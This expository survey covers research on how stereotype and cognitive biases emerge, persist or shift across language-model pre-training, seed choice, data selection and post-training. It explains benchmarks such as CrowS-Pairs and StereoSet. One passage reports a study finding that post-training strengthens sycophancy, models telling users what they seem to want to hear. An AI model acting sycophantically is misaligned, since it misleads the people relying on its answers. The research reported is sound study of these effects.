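Testing a finished model can reveal a bias, but not when it appeared. Researchers need checkpoints from throughout training to find that out, and developers rarely release them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, counted only one public checkpoint per model for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They released 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, along with the training text and a tool that shows which text was used at any training step. Anyone can therefore resume training one of these models from an earlier checkpoint on different text and compare the result with the original.

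### The first studies, 2022 and 2023

In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues trained a small model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved checkpoints as it learned. The model gradually concentrated its information about gender in one of the numbers that represent each word. After about four passes through the text, that number alone was enough to separate male words such as "son" from female words such as "daughter" with about 90% accuracy.

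Early in training, the model's gender bias about a job depended mostly on how common the word for that job was. "Nurse", which occurred 783 times in the text, became linked to women sooner than "receptionist", which occurred 66 times. Later, the bias correlated at about 0.4 with the real shares of men and women in American jobs.

In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) found that bias developed in a less orderly way. They used checkpoints of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words. For each of 923 professions, they gave the models a sentence such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she".

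This ratio kept changing long after the models' predictions had stopped improving. In the second half of RoBERTa's training, the standard deviation of the ratio ranged from 21% to 95% of its average, depending on the profession. Scores from five BERT training runs with different seeds had a correlation of only about 0.60. Tang and Jiang therefore argued against treating gender bias as a fixed property of a model's design and training text. But they used one short sentence per profession, so some of the variation may come from the test.

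Neither study changed the training text, so neither could show that the text caused the bias. Biderman and colleagues retrained four Pythia models from the point where 7% of training remained, using the same remaining text in the same order but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model, they also did this with the last 21%. Gender bias scores fell at every model size on two benchmarks. On one of them, WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to jobs according to gender stereotypes, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

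Since only the pronouns differed, they must have caused the change. But the change may not mean that the models stereotyped less. If half the jobs in a test are stereotypically male and half female, a model that prefers "she" for every job scores 50%, which looks unbiased. That preference alone cannot take the score past 50%, so something more must have changed in the largest model.

### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score bias

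Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed bias through every stage of training and across many more groups of people. They tested over 780 checkpoints, mostly from Pythia and from OLMo 2, a family of open models made by the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the checkpoints come from ten training runs with different random seeds, and others from 25 models trained on different selections of text.

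Most of their results come from two benchmarks. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains pairs of sentences, written by American crowdworkers, that differ only in the group they describe. One pair in the current version is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group the same and changes the description. For example, a model has to complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) or "fish" (a check that the model can recognise nonsense).

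The model does not answer a question in either test. Yahia and colleagues calculate how probable it finds each sentence, take the logarithm, and divide by the sentence's length in bytes (about one per letter). The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher result:

log P(stereotyped sentence) ÷ its length > log P(other sentence) ÷ its length

A model with no preference should score 50% on CrowS-Pairs, but 50% is not a reliable baseline for every category. Before any training, when it could not have learned a stereotype, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 46% overall, 57% on gender and 21% on religion.

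The correction for length is a likely reason. An untrained model finds all tokens (the words and parts of words that it reads) about equally probable. Suppose two sentences have 20 tokens each, every token has a log-probability of −11, and one sentence says "Christians" where the other says "Jews". The sentences are 106 and 100 letters long:

−220 ÷ 106 ≈ −2.08

−220 ÷ 100 = −2.20

The sentence about Christians scores higher because "Christians" is a longer word. By the end of pre-training, the religion score had doubled to 43%, but compared with 50% this still looks like a slight preference against stereotypes.

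A model may assign a higher probability to a sentence about John than to one about Shaniqua just because "John" is a more common name. To avoid this problem, Nangia and colleagues originally scored only the words that the two sentences share. Yahia's team scored whole sentences, so their scores can also reflect how common the names are. The change in score over training is therefore more informative than the score at any one point.

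### When the preferences appear

Pre-training the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion weights, took 1,907,359 steps. Yahia and colleagues found that its bias scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of the total. The table compares its CrowS-Pairs score with its performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

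| Point in training | CrowS-Pairs score | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | over 20,000 |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9% | 13.6 |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% | 6.6 |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 4.8 |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 5.4 |
| End of post-training | 59.7% | 6.2 |

Mid-training is a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training that uses a different selection of text. Neither mid-training nor post-training changed the overall score. Almost two-thirds of the rise during pre-training happened in the first 10,000 steps, so 6.82% is a cautious estimate of how early the preferences appear. The larger OLMo 2 models and a Pythia model of similar size also acquired most of their bias early.

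The overall score was steady, but the scores for some categories changed between the end of mid-training and the end of post-training. The score for gender rose from 62.2% to 65.6%, and the score for race fell from 60.0% to 56.3%. The score for sexual orientation fell from 48.4% to 40.9%, but that category has only 93 pairs, so the drop amounts to seven pairs.

Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes appear early because they are common word patterns, which a model learns the same way as the rest of language. Across the pre-training checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with performance on LAMBADA. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be correlated. The model also kept improving at predicting words long after its bias score had nearly stopped rising.

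### The link with word co-occurrence

A more direct test compares the model's preferences with its training text. For a group word u and a descriptive word v, Yahia and colleagues counted how often v appeared within 40 words of u in a large sample of the text. They then calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which allows for how common each word is:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

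Suppose a million words of text contain "girls" and "soft" 1,000 times each and "determined" 500 times. "Soft" appears near "girls" eight times and "determined" appears near it once. Estimating each probability as a count divided by a million gives:

PMI(girls, soft) = log₂ [8 × 1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1,000)] = 3

PMI(girls, determined) = log₂ [1 × 1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 500)] = 1

The difference of 2 means that the text ties "girls" to "soft" four times as strongly as to "determined", after allowing for the fact that "soft" is the more common word. (The actual calculation adds one to each count, so that a pair of words that never meet does not require the logarithm of zero.)

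The researchers then ranked the benchmark items by this difference and by the model's preference for the stereotype and, after removing the effects of word frequency and sentence length, measured how well the two rankings agreed. The rankings showed no positive correlation before training, but showed a clear one from step 2,000 onwards, on both benchmarks and in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. The correlation lasted through OLMo 2's post-training and also held for most of the groups separately.

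This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from words that often appear near each other in the training text. It goes further than the 2016 word-embedding test, which did not count words in that text. It is still a correlation, because nobody removed "soft" from passages near "girls" and retrained the model. The Pythia pronoun experiment is stronger evidence of causation, but only for pronouns.

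### Different seeds, same text

If training text alone determined a model's biases, models trained on the same text should have the same biases. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made it possible to test this in *PolyPythias* by training Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Yahia and colleagues tested the ten versions of the largest size, which has 410 million weights.

In all ten runs, scores rose quickly at first and then leveled off. Final scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%, a spread of about 3.9 percentage points. For physical appearance alone, the spread was about 19.4 points, from 45.83% to 65.28%. The researchers conclude that an overall score can hide large differences in particular types of bias, and that choosing a random seed that happens to score well is not a reliable way to reduce bias.

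The contrast between these two spreads owes a lot to the size of the test. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, of which only 72 concern physical appearance, so the highest and lowest of the ten models differed on a net 14 pairs. Suppose a model settled every pair by tossing a coin. The standard deviation of its score would be:

all 1,677 pairs: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,677) ≈ 1.2 points

72 pairs: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 72) ≈ 5.9 points

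The standard deviations across the ten models were 1.21 and 5.91 points. The close match to coin flips is partly luck, because models trained on the same text should agree on many pairs and so vary less than coin flips would. They did vary less in most categories. The spread was 12.31 points for disability, which has 65 pairs, and 5.41 points for religion, which has 111. Physical appearance may therefore be unusually sensitive to the seed, but with ten categories, one was likely to stand out by chance.

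Van der Wal and colleagues had already suspected that large variations in gender bias between their runs came more from unreliable benchmarks than from real differences. They also found that two of the ten runs, seeds 3 and 4, had gone wrong in training, with sudden jumps in prediction error. These two runs have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores in the later study. Without them, the overall spread falls from 3.94 points to 2.02.

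So chance in training changes which stereotyped sentences a model prefers, and a developer who tests one run may get a misleading figure for a small category. There is much weaker evidence that chance changes how stereotyped a model is overall.

### Different text, unpredictable effects

To study the effect of the training text itself, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models from a collection called DataDecide. Each has about a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models differ only in the selection of text. Five were trained on different mixtures of two text datasets, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline.

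| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

On StereoSet, the model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than the models trained on either collection alone, although one would expect a mixture to score between the two. The researchers call such effects non-monotonic, meaning that the score does not consistently rise or fall as the share of DCLM-Baseline increases. But each StereoSet score has a margin of error of about two points, which is enough to explain the irregularity. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rose with each increase in that share, as a simple explanation based on training data would predict.

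Developers often use a program to rate documents for quality and keep only the best, and this filtering also had a puzzling effect on bias scores. Keeping the top 10% of a collection called Falcon+CC raised the model's CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points, but applying the same filter to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.85 points. The StereoSet score rose in both cases, by 2.00 and 1.00 points respectively.

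Some of this could be chance. The comparison used one training run for each selection of text, and the ten Pythia runs differed by up to 3.94 points even though they were all trained on the same text. The fall of 1.85 points is too small to show that the filter reduces bias in DCLM-Baseline. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender score closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

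A much stricter filter, which kept the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a program for finding educational text rated highest, reduced the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00%. The 95% confidence intervals for these two scores do not overlap, so this effect is too large to dismiss in the same way. The StereoSet score fell by only about two points, though, so the size of the benefit depends on the test.

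The 25 selections of text produced a spread of 7.75 points on CrowS-Pairs, about twice that of the ten seeds, so the choice of text clearly matters. But these results are evidence against the idea that developers can predict the effect of that choice from a general label such as "higher quality", or from one benchmark.

### A gender gap that appeared late

*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, seems to contradict the finding that bias appears early. The researchers gave Pythia models WinoBias sentences about two people, in which a pronoun can refer to only one of them, and asked whether one of the two was male, female or of unspecified gender. In a similar sentence, "The mechanic phoned the receptionist and thanked her," the receptionist is female and the mechanic's gender is unspecified.

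Researchers measured how far a model's probability for the right answer fell below 100%, and compared cases where that answer was "male" with cases where it was "female". In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the two results stayed close until about training step 80,000 of 143,000. The model then became much more confident when the right answer was "male".

Stopping training at step 80,000 would have made the difference between the sexes 92.5% smaller (0.05 instead of 0.73) and the model 1.7% less accurate on LAMBADA. The formula that Patel and colleagues print cannot produce a difference above 0.5, so these figures must use some other scale. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

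Differences in method can explain why this gap opened so late. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet record only which sentence a model prefers, not how strongly, so a bias can grow for a long time without changing the score. The Apple team found this problem when they compared their measure with the all-or-nothing score from the original Pythia paper, which barely moved at step 80,000. Their models also had to understand a question, which is harder than preferring one sentence to another.

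The case for stopping training early as general advice is weak. Patel and colleagues repeated each test five times, changing only the order of the answer options, so the late gap comes from a single training run. Another seed might have produced it at a different time or not at all. They acknowledge that stopping early could make other biases worse and that it works around the bias instead of removing it. Stopping early would also do little for the preferences that CrowS-Pairs measures, since a model acquires most of those before it becomes useful.

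### Activation patching

The benchmark scores suggest that post-training leaves most stereotyped preferences unchanged. But even when a model's score stays the same, post-training could have changed how the model produces its answers. Yahia and colleagues looked for such changes with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal calculation to see what effect that part has.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The method works as follows for the sentences "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and "Italy is known for being full of diligent people".

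1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally. The researchers save every activation and record how much more probable the model finds the stereotyped sentence.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", so that the model can no longer tell properly which country the sentences are about. The preference for the stereotype usually shrinks.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, for one token at one layer. If the preference returns, that activation helps to cause it.

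They express the result as a share of the lost preference:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

For gender stereotypes in the smallest OLMo 2 model before post-training, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. (These are differences in average log-probability per token.) Putting back the first layer's activation for the group word raised it to about 0.212:

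(0.212 − 0.145) ÷ (0.241 − 0.145) ≈ 0.70

That one activation therefore recovered about 70% of what the noise had removed, but the noise had removed only 40% of the preference. Across the four models tested before post-training, the noise removed between 29% and 85% of the preference, depending on the model and the type of stereotype. The remaining preference may partly reflect incomplete scrambling, but it could also exist because a word like "lazy" is more common than "diligent" whatever country a sentence is about. If so, part of what StereoSet counts as stereotyping is unrelated to the group.

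The researchers also tested whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype by swapping activations between versions of the same model. They put an activation saved from the model before post-training into the corrupted run of the post-trained version, then did the reverse. If the representation had changed, the other version's activation should work less well than the model's own. It worked about equally well in all three model families with a post-trained version. At the first layer, the share recovered differed by at most 0.024.

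This suggests that post-training left the mechanisms behind these stereotypes in place. But the first-layer result was expected, because post-training had barely changed the weights. The typical cosine similarity between matching sets of weights before and after was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. The similar results at later layers, where the model has combined the group word with the rest of the sentence, are more informative.

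The strength of the preferences did change somewhat.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Post-training did not clearly weaken any of the stereotypes tested in these models. Only three of these nine changes are statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three are increases: gender and profession in OLMo 2, and profession in Qwen2.5.

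### Whether debiasing has to happen in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training, and that developers should not rely on post-training. Their results support a narrower claim, that the post-training these particular models received did little to change which sentences they assigned high probability to. The study did not test any post-training designed to reduce stereotypes, so it cannot show that such training fails.

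People can still reduce a bias late in training, or afterwards, even if it appeared early. Most of the rise in bias came in the first 7% of OLMo 2's pre-training, but the Pythia experiment reduced gender bias by changing pronouns in the last 7% of pre-training. Stronger evidence comes from the small Wikipedia model of 2022, where Van der Wal and colleagues removed gender information from the word representations after training. This reduced bias in a sentence-comparison task with little harm to the model's predictions. It worked much better at the end of training than after the first pass through the text, because by the end the gender information was concentrated in one place. The model was tiny by current standards, so the same method may not work on a large one.

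The largest model that Yahia's team tested had 13 billion weights, and they used activation patching only on models with up to about 1.5 billion. They list the lack of larger models and the limited benchmarks as limitations.

The most serious limit is that CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure the probability a model assigns to sentences, not how it responds to requests. Post-training mainly aims to change those responses, so a post-trained model might assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence and still decline to write it.

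Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred certain answer letters, even after post-training. Since BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly over A, B and C, a model that always answers "A" appears unbiased. The researchers therefore warned against trusting these scores for early checkpoints.

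*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia and Hoyle, 2026) found clearer effects of post-training in what models write. Gadhia and Hoyle had checkpoints of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, write stories about imaginary people with a given job and education. When the description left the person's gender open, each stage of post-training made the model more likely to make the person a woman. When the description stated the gender, post-training made stories about men more varied, while stories about women gained less variety or none.

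These results fit the hiring tests in which most newer models slightly favoured women. They show that post-training can change socially important behaviour, so a developer worried about bias in stories or hiring decisions has reason to work on post-training too. They don't show that post-training makes models fairer, since a shift towards women can correct an existing imbalance or create a new one.

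The advice to intervene in pre-training also lacks a tested method. The 25 selections of text show that pre-training choices can affect bias scores, and the strict educational filter is a promising candidate. But most of the changes had small or inconsistent effects. Developers can't yet predict which will help, and each failed attempt on a large model would be expensive.

### Bias types that are groups of people

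Yahia and colleagues report results for 11 "bias types", including age, race and religion. These types are based on the people a stereotype is about, whereas most of the earlier classifications divide biases by their source. Nangia and colleagues took their nine categories from a list of characteristics that American law protects against discrimination at work, and Nadeem and colleagues chose gender, profession, race and religion.

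A score for one of these groups therefore doesn't show where the bias came from. If a model prefers "Old people can't learn new tricks" to the same sentence about young people, several of the sources on Suresh and Guttag's list could explain it.

| Source | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Historical bias | The training text accurately records that many people believe this |
| Representation bias | The text contains too little about old people who learn new skills |
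| Learning bias | Training favoured common phrases and neglected rarer ones |
| Evaluation bias | The sentence resembles the proverb about old dogs and new tricks, so the test misjudges the model |

The benchmark puts all four under "age", though they call for different remedies and in the last case the model may need none. The correlation with word co-occurrence doesn't distinguish them either. "Old" may often appear near "can't learn" because of what people believe, because of which documents the developers collected, or because of the proverb.

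The groups also overlap. A stereotype about female engineers, for example, concerns both gender and profession. Nangia and colleagues had annotators choose the single best label for each pair, because allowing several made the labels much less reliable. A change in the "gender" score may therefore not reflect stereotypes about women that the annotators labeled as race or age.

Sorting biases by group still helps identify who might be harmed by a model. Experiments that vary the training text and random seed begin to show how a model becomes biased, but the causes they test don't fit neatly into the older lists. Changing the selection of text may alter historical and representation bias at once. A random seed has no obvious place in Suresh and Guttag's list because it is neither a fault in the data nor a training method that neglects rare cases. The closest category is Hellström and colleagues'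 hyper-parameter bias, which comes from settings that people choose, but developers seldom choose a seed for its effect on bias.

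## Whether tuning, imitation or deployment adds bias, 2024 to 2026

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training largely preserved a model's stereotyped preferences, while Gadhia and Hoyle found that it changed how often a model's stories were about women. The three main explanations of how post-training affects bias make different predictions.

- Post-training creates bias. A model should lack the bias beforehand, and different models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases.
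- It reveals bias that was already there. One model should then show similar biases whatever data developers tune it on.
- It hides bias. Answers to direct questions about a group should improve, while indirect tests should show little change.

Each explanation could be right about some biases and wrong about others.

### Swapping the tuning data

In 2024, Itay Itzhak and three colleagues reported that models often had stronger cognitive biases after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from sample requests and answers. People write many of the sample answers, so their errors of judgment could end up in the model. But another team had brought out strong abilities by tuning a model on only 1,000 good examples, which suggests that tuning mostly draws on what a model has already learned.

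Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested these possibilities by swapping tuning data between two models. Developers had originally tuned OLMo (7 billion weights) on Tulu 2, a collection of conversations, and T5 (11 billion weights) on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on each collection with three random seeds, for twelve tuned models in total.

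They then tested 32 cognitive biases, 30 of them with 1,000 cases each. A case compares a neutral prompt with one that adds something irrelevant. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a new project. The second prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. In simplified form, the score is:

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ the larger of a₁ and a₂

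Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt and a₂ is the answer to the other prompt. The sign k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a bias in the direction people usually show. If mentioning 74% raises the model's answer from 40% to 50%, the score is 0.2.

Two of the biases show what the different explanations would look like. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
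|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (judging a valid argument by how believable it is) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias (giving more weight to bad news) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias depends on the model. Switching from OLMo to T5 raises the average score by about 0.3, while switching the tuning data hardly changes it. Negativity bias seems to depend on the tuning data, since both models average below zero after Tulu 2 and above zero after Flan. But this could be chance, because the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu 2 varied widely, scoring −0.68, −0.03 and 0.10.

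To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which points lay close together. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the other group, then:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no grouping at all.

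| How the models are grouped | Using 32 bias scores | Using 6,000 scores for separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| By original model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. The same pattern appeared in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of these biases.

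There is good evidence that pre-training affects bias more than tuning does, but models group only loosely by pre-training. Models with different pre-training were about 12% further apart than models that shared it. Tuning data also had a statistically significant effect on the scenario scores. The measured effect of pre-training includes the effects of everything else that differs between OLMo and T5, such as their size and design.

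Chance also seems to matter more than the paper suggests when it calls the variation between seeds moderate. For T5 tuned on Flan, the published scores have an average standard deviation of about 0.13 across seeds, while the average bias is only about 0.09 away from zero. Yet the same three models all scored 51% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Averaging over seeds helps, but the averages still correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions.

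The amount of tuning may also matter. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their T5 models averaged 0.19 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group) and 0.10 for belief bias, compared with 0.90 and 0.50 for Flan-T5, the original tuned version. So pre-training might determine the direction of a bias while tuning determines much of its strength.

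That would mean tuning does something between creating bias and revealing it. Before tuning, neither OLMo nor T5 had a belief bias distinguishable from zero. Tuning made one appear in both models, but in opposite directions.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Before post-training, models almost never followed such cues, but their internal activations already contained a faint trace of the bias. Post-training made this trace three to five times stronger and made it affect the models' answers. Whether tuning is said to create the bias or amplify it can therefore depend on whether one examines only the answers or also the activations.

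The stages are also becoming harder to separate. Qwen's developers used earlier, already tuned models to filter the pre-training text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A bias from one model's post-training could therefore enter the next model's pre-training. Hellström and colleagues call this inherited bias.

### Overt and covert bias

The best-known evidence that tuning hides bias comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 language models tweets in African-American English and in standardised American English, without mentioning race. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one with "they be feelin too real" and one with "they feel too real". The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions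 of the writer.

The adjectives that models linked most strongly to African-American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people, including those recorded in 1933. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models also convicted more often when those words were in African-American English (68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% when they were not).

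Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and rated the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: the prompt mentions African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: the prompt only contains the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the tests grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points because the overt associations improved while the covert ones did not change significantly. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback obscures underlying racism without removing it. They suggest that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but do not include examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

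"Obscures" may be the wrong word, since it implies that both tests measure the same attitude. Hofmann and colleagues call dialect prejudice a fundamentally different kind of bias. If they are right, human feedback reduced one bias and left another unchanged. Either way, a developer who tests only with direct questions may wrongly think the problem is solved.

OpenAI may also have changed more than human feedback between the two models. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by doing the training themselves. They tuned Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using three methods that learn from preferences between pairs of answers, and used one of the methods on Mistral. They then repeated the dialect test. For each trait, they calculated:

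association = average of log [P(trait | African-American English) ÷ P(trait | standardised English)]

If a model finds "lazy" twice as probable after the first kind of tweet, the association is log 2, or about 0.69.

In one experiment, tuning raised Llama 3's covert associations by an average of 0.175, which is an increase of about 19% in the ratio of probabilities. Nearly every trait became slightly more associated with African-American English, and by a similar amount (the standard deviation across traits was 0.031), so the differences between traits changed little. The changes in overt associations varied more. Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of the training examples into African-American English, but tuning on these did not remove the covert pattern either.

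Llama 3 showed a less simple pattern than the earlier study found. It linked both very good and very bad traits to African-American English, and neutral ones to standardised English. Its overt associations with African Americans were negative, unlike those of GPT-3.5. Meta's tuned version, which had far more post-training, came closer to treating all traits alike, but it linked most of them to standardised English, so its developers seem to have replaced one bias with another.

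These results are good evidence that ordinary post-training does not remove dialect bias. They don't rule out that other post-training could, because the preference data covered general helpfulness and harmlessness, and Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

Post-training might add dialect bias. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African-American English and often gave other texts higher scores. Training a model to earn high scores from such a program could teach it to avoid the dialect.

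### Gender and jobs from training text to tuned model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, followed gender bias about jobs through all the stages of a single model. They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 jobs from Dolma, the pre-training text of an early OLMo model, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. In this sample, only 28 jobs were linked more often to women. They then collected over three million responses about these jobs from the model before tuning and from two tuned versions.

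Their main measure is the distance from an even split, so a job with 75% men or 75% women scores 0.25.

| Stage | All jobs | Construction | Healthcare support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Model before tuning | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| After preference tuning as well | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The untuned model amplified the skew in its training text, from a typical split of about 75 to 25 to about 85 to 15. Tuning then changed the direction of the skew. The fully tuned model overrepresented women in most jobs, and in healthcare support an almost even split had become about 87 to 13. The matching averages in the first and last rows therefore don't show that tuning brought the model back to its training data.

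The instruction-tuning data does not fully explain the change in the tuned models, since 61% of its gendered associations with jobs were male. The preference data may explain more, because the preferred answers had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%). Training a model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones could push it past an even split. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by retraining the model without the preference data. They also gave the untuned model sentences to finish and the tuned models questions to answer, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the change.

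Post-training greatly increased the overall share of women, but traditionally male jobs still had the fewest. It therefore only partly changed which jobs the model associated with women, and none of the three explanations quite fits.

### Imitating people's biases

A model might also acquire a bias from text that is not itself biased. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, propose two ways this could happen. First, a model may wrongly infer a preference from what people do. For example, it might conclude that someone who takes two dollars over one yen prefers dollars in general. Second, a model may imitate behaviour that a text explicitly describes as a bias. They tested these ideas in four studies with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, using 100 separate sessions for each condition and model.

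The first two studies used two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In the first, the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, or the reverse. The models then chose between a lottery that always paid 10 coins, in one currency or the other, and a fixed sum. The reported preference influenced the models' choices in 37.5% of sessions when following it cost nothing, and in 17% when it meant accepting five coins instead of ten.

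In the second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies were equal. The models still favoured Tenits, to a similar extent. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical, but their prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A human reader might well have taken that as a hint that people liked Tenits more.

The other two studies concerned loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Its strength, λ, is the loss's weight divided by the gain's. A coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5 gains 50 cents on average, but someone with a λ of 1.8 would refuse it, because losing $5 matters as much to them as winning $9.

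In the third study, the prompt described a made-up experiment whose participants were either averse to losses or keen to gamble. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 with the loss-averse participants and about 0.93 with the keen gamblers. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the stated number of participants between 10,583 and 43 made almost no difference.

For the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion.

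| Review | λ in people | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The third review, which reported a λ of 1.31, produced results in between. Without any abstract, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. The effect was smaller but still clear when GPT-4o read the full papers. It became more loss averse, with a λ of 1.52, after reading the paper by Brown and colleagues, which describes loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih say that research on biases could therefore become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

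The instructions in the fourth study give a less surprising explanation, because they required the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A model given only a report that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains may reasonably assume it should answer as those people would. A better test would let the model use everything it knew and ask it to maximise its winnings.

All four studies also changed the prompt, not the training data. They show how models use a description of human behaviour in the prompt, but not whether such descriptions in the training data caused any model's biases. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes papers on loss aversion, then comparing the models' choices.

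Imitation of this kind is probably best seen as another form of copying. The model copies reported behaviour, and the report can be accurate and critical, which makes this similar to historical bias. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a filter that removes prejudiced or irrational text would keep a careful scientific paper about irrationality, and so might not help. Changing the prompt may help more. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o consider all the lotteries together instead of one at a time, the reported behaviour affected its choices only where gains and losses were equal, so imitation cost nothing.

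### Changes after training

Developers can alter a model's biases after training, for example by compressing the model through quantization. The overall bias score may not show this, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. If 50 of 100 answers are biased, and quantization makes ten of them unbiased and ten of the other 50 biased, the total is still 50.

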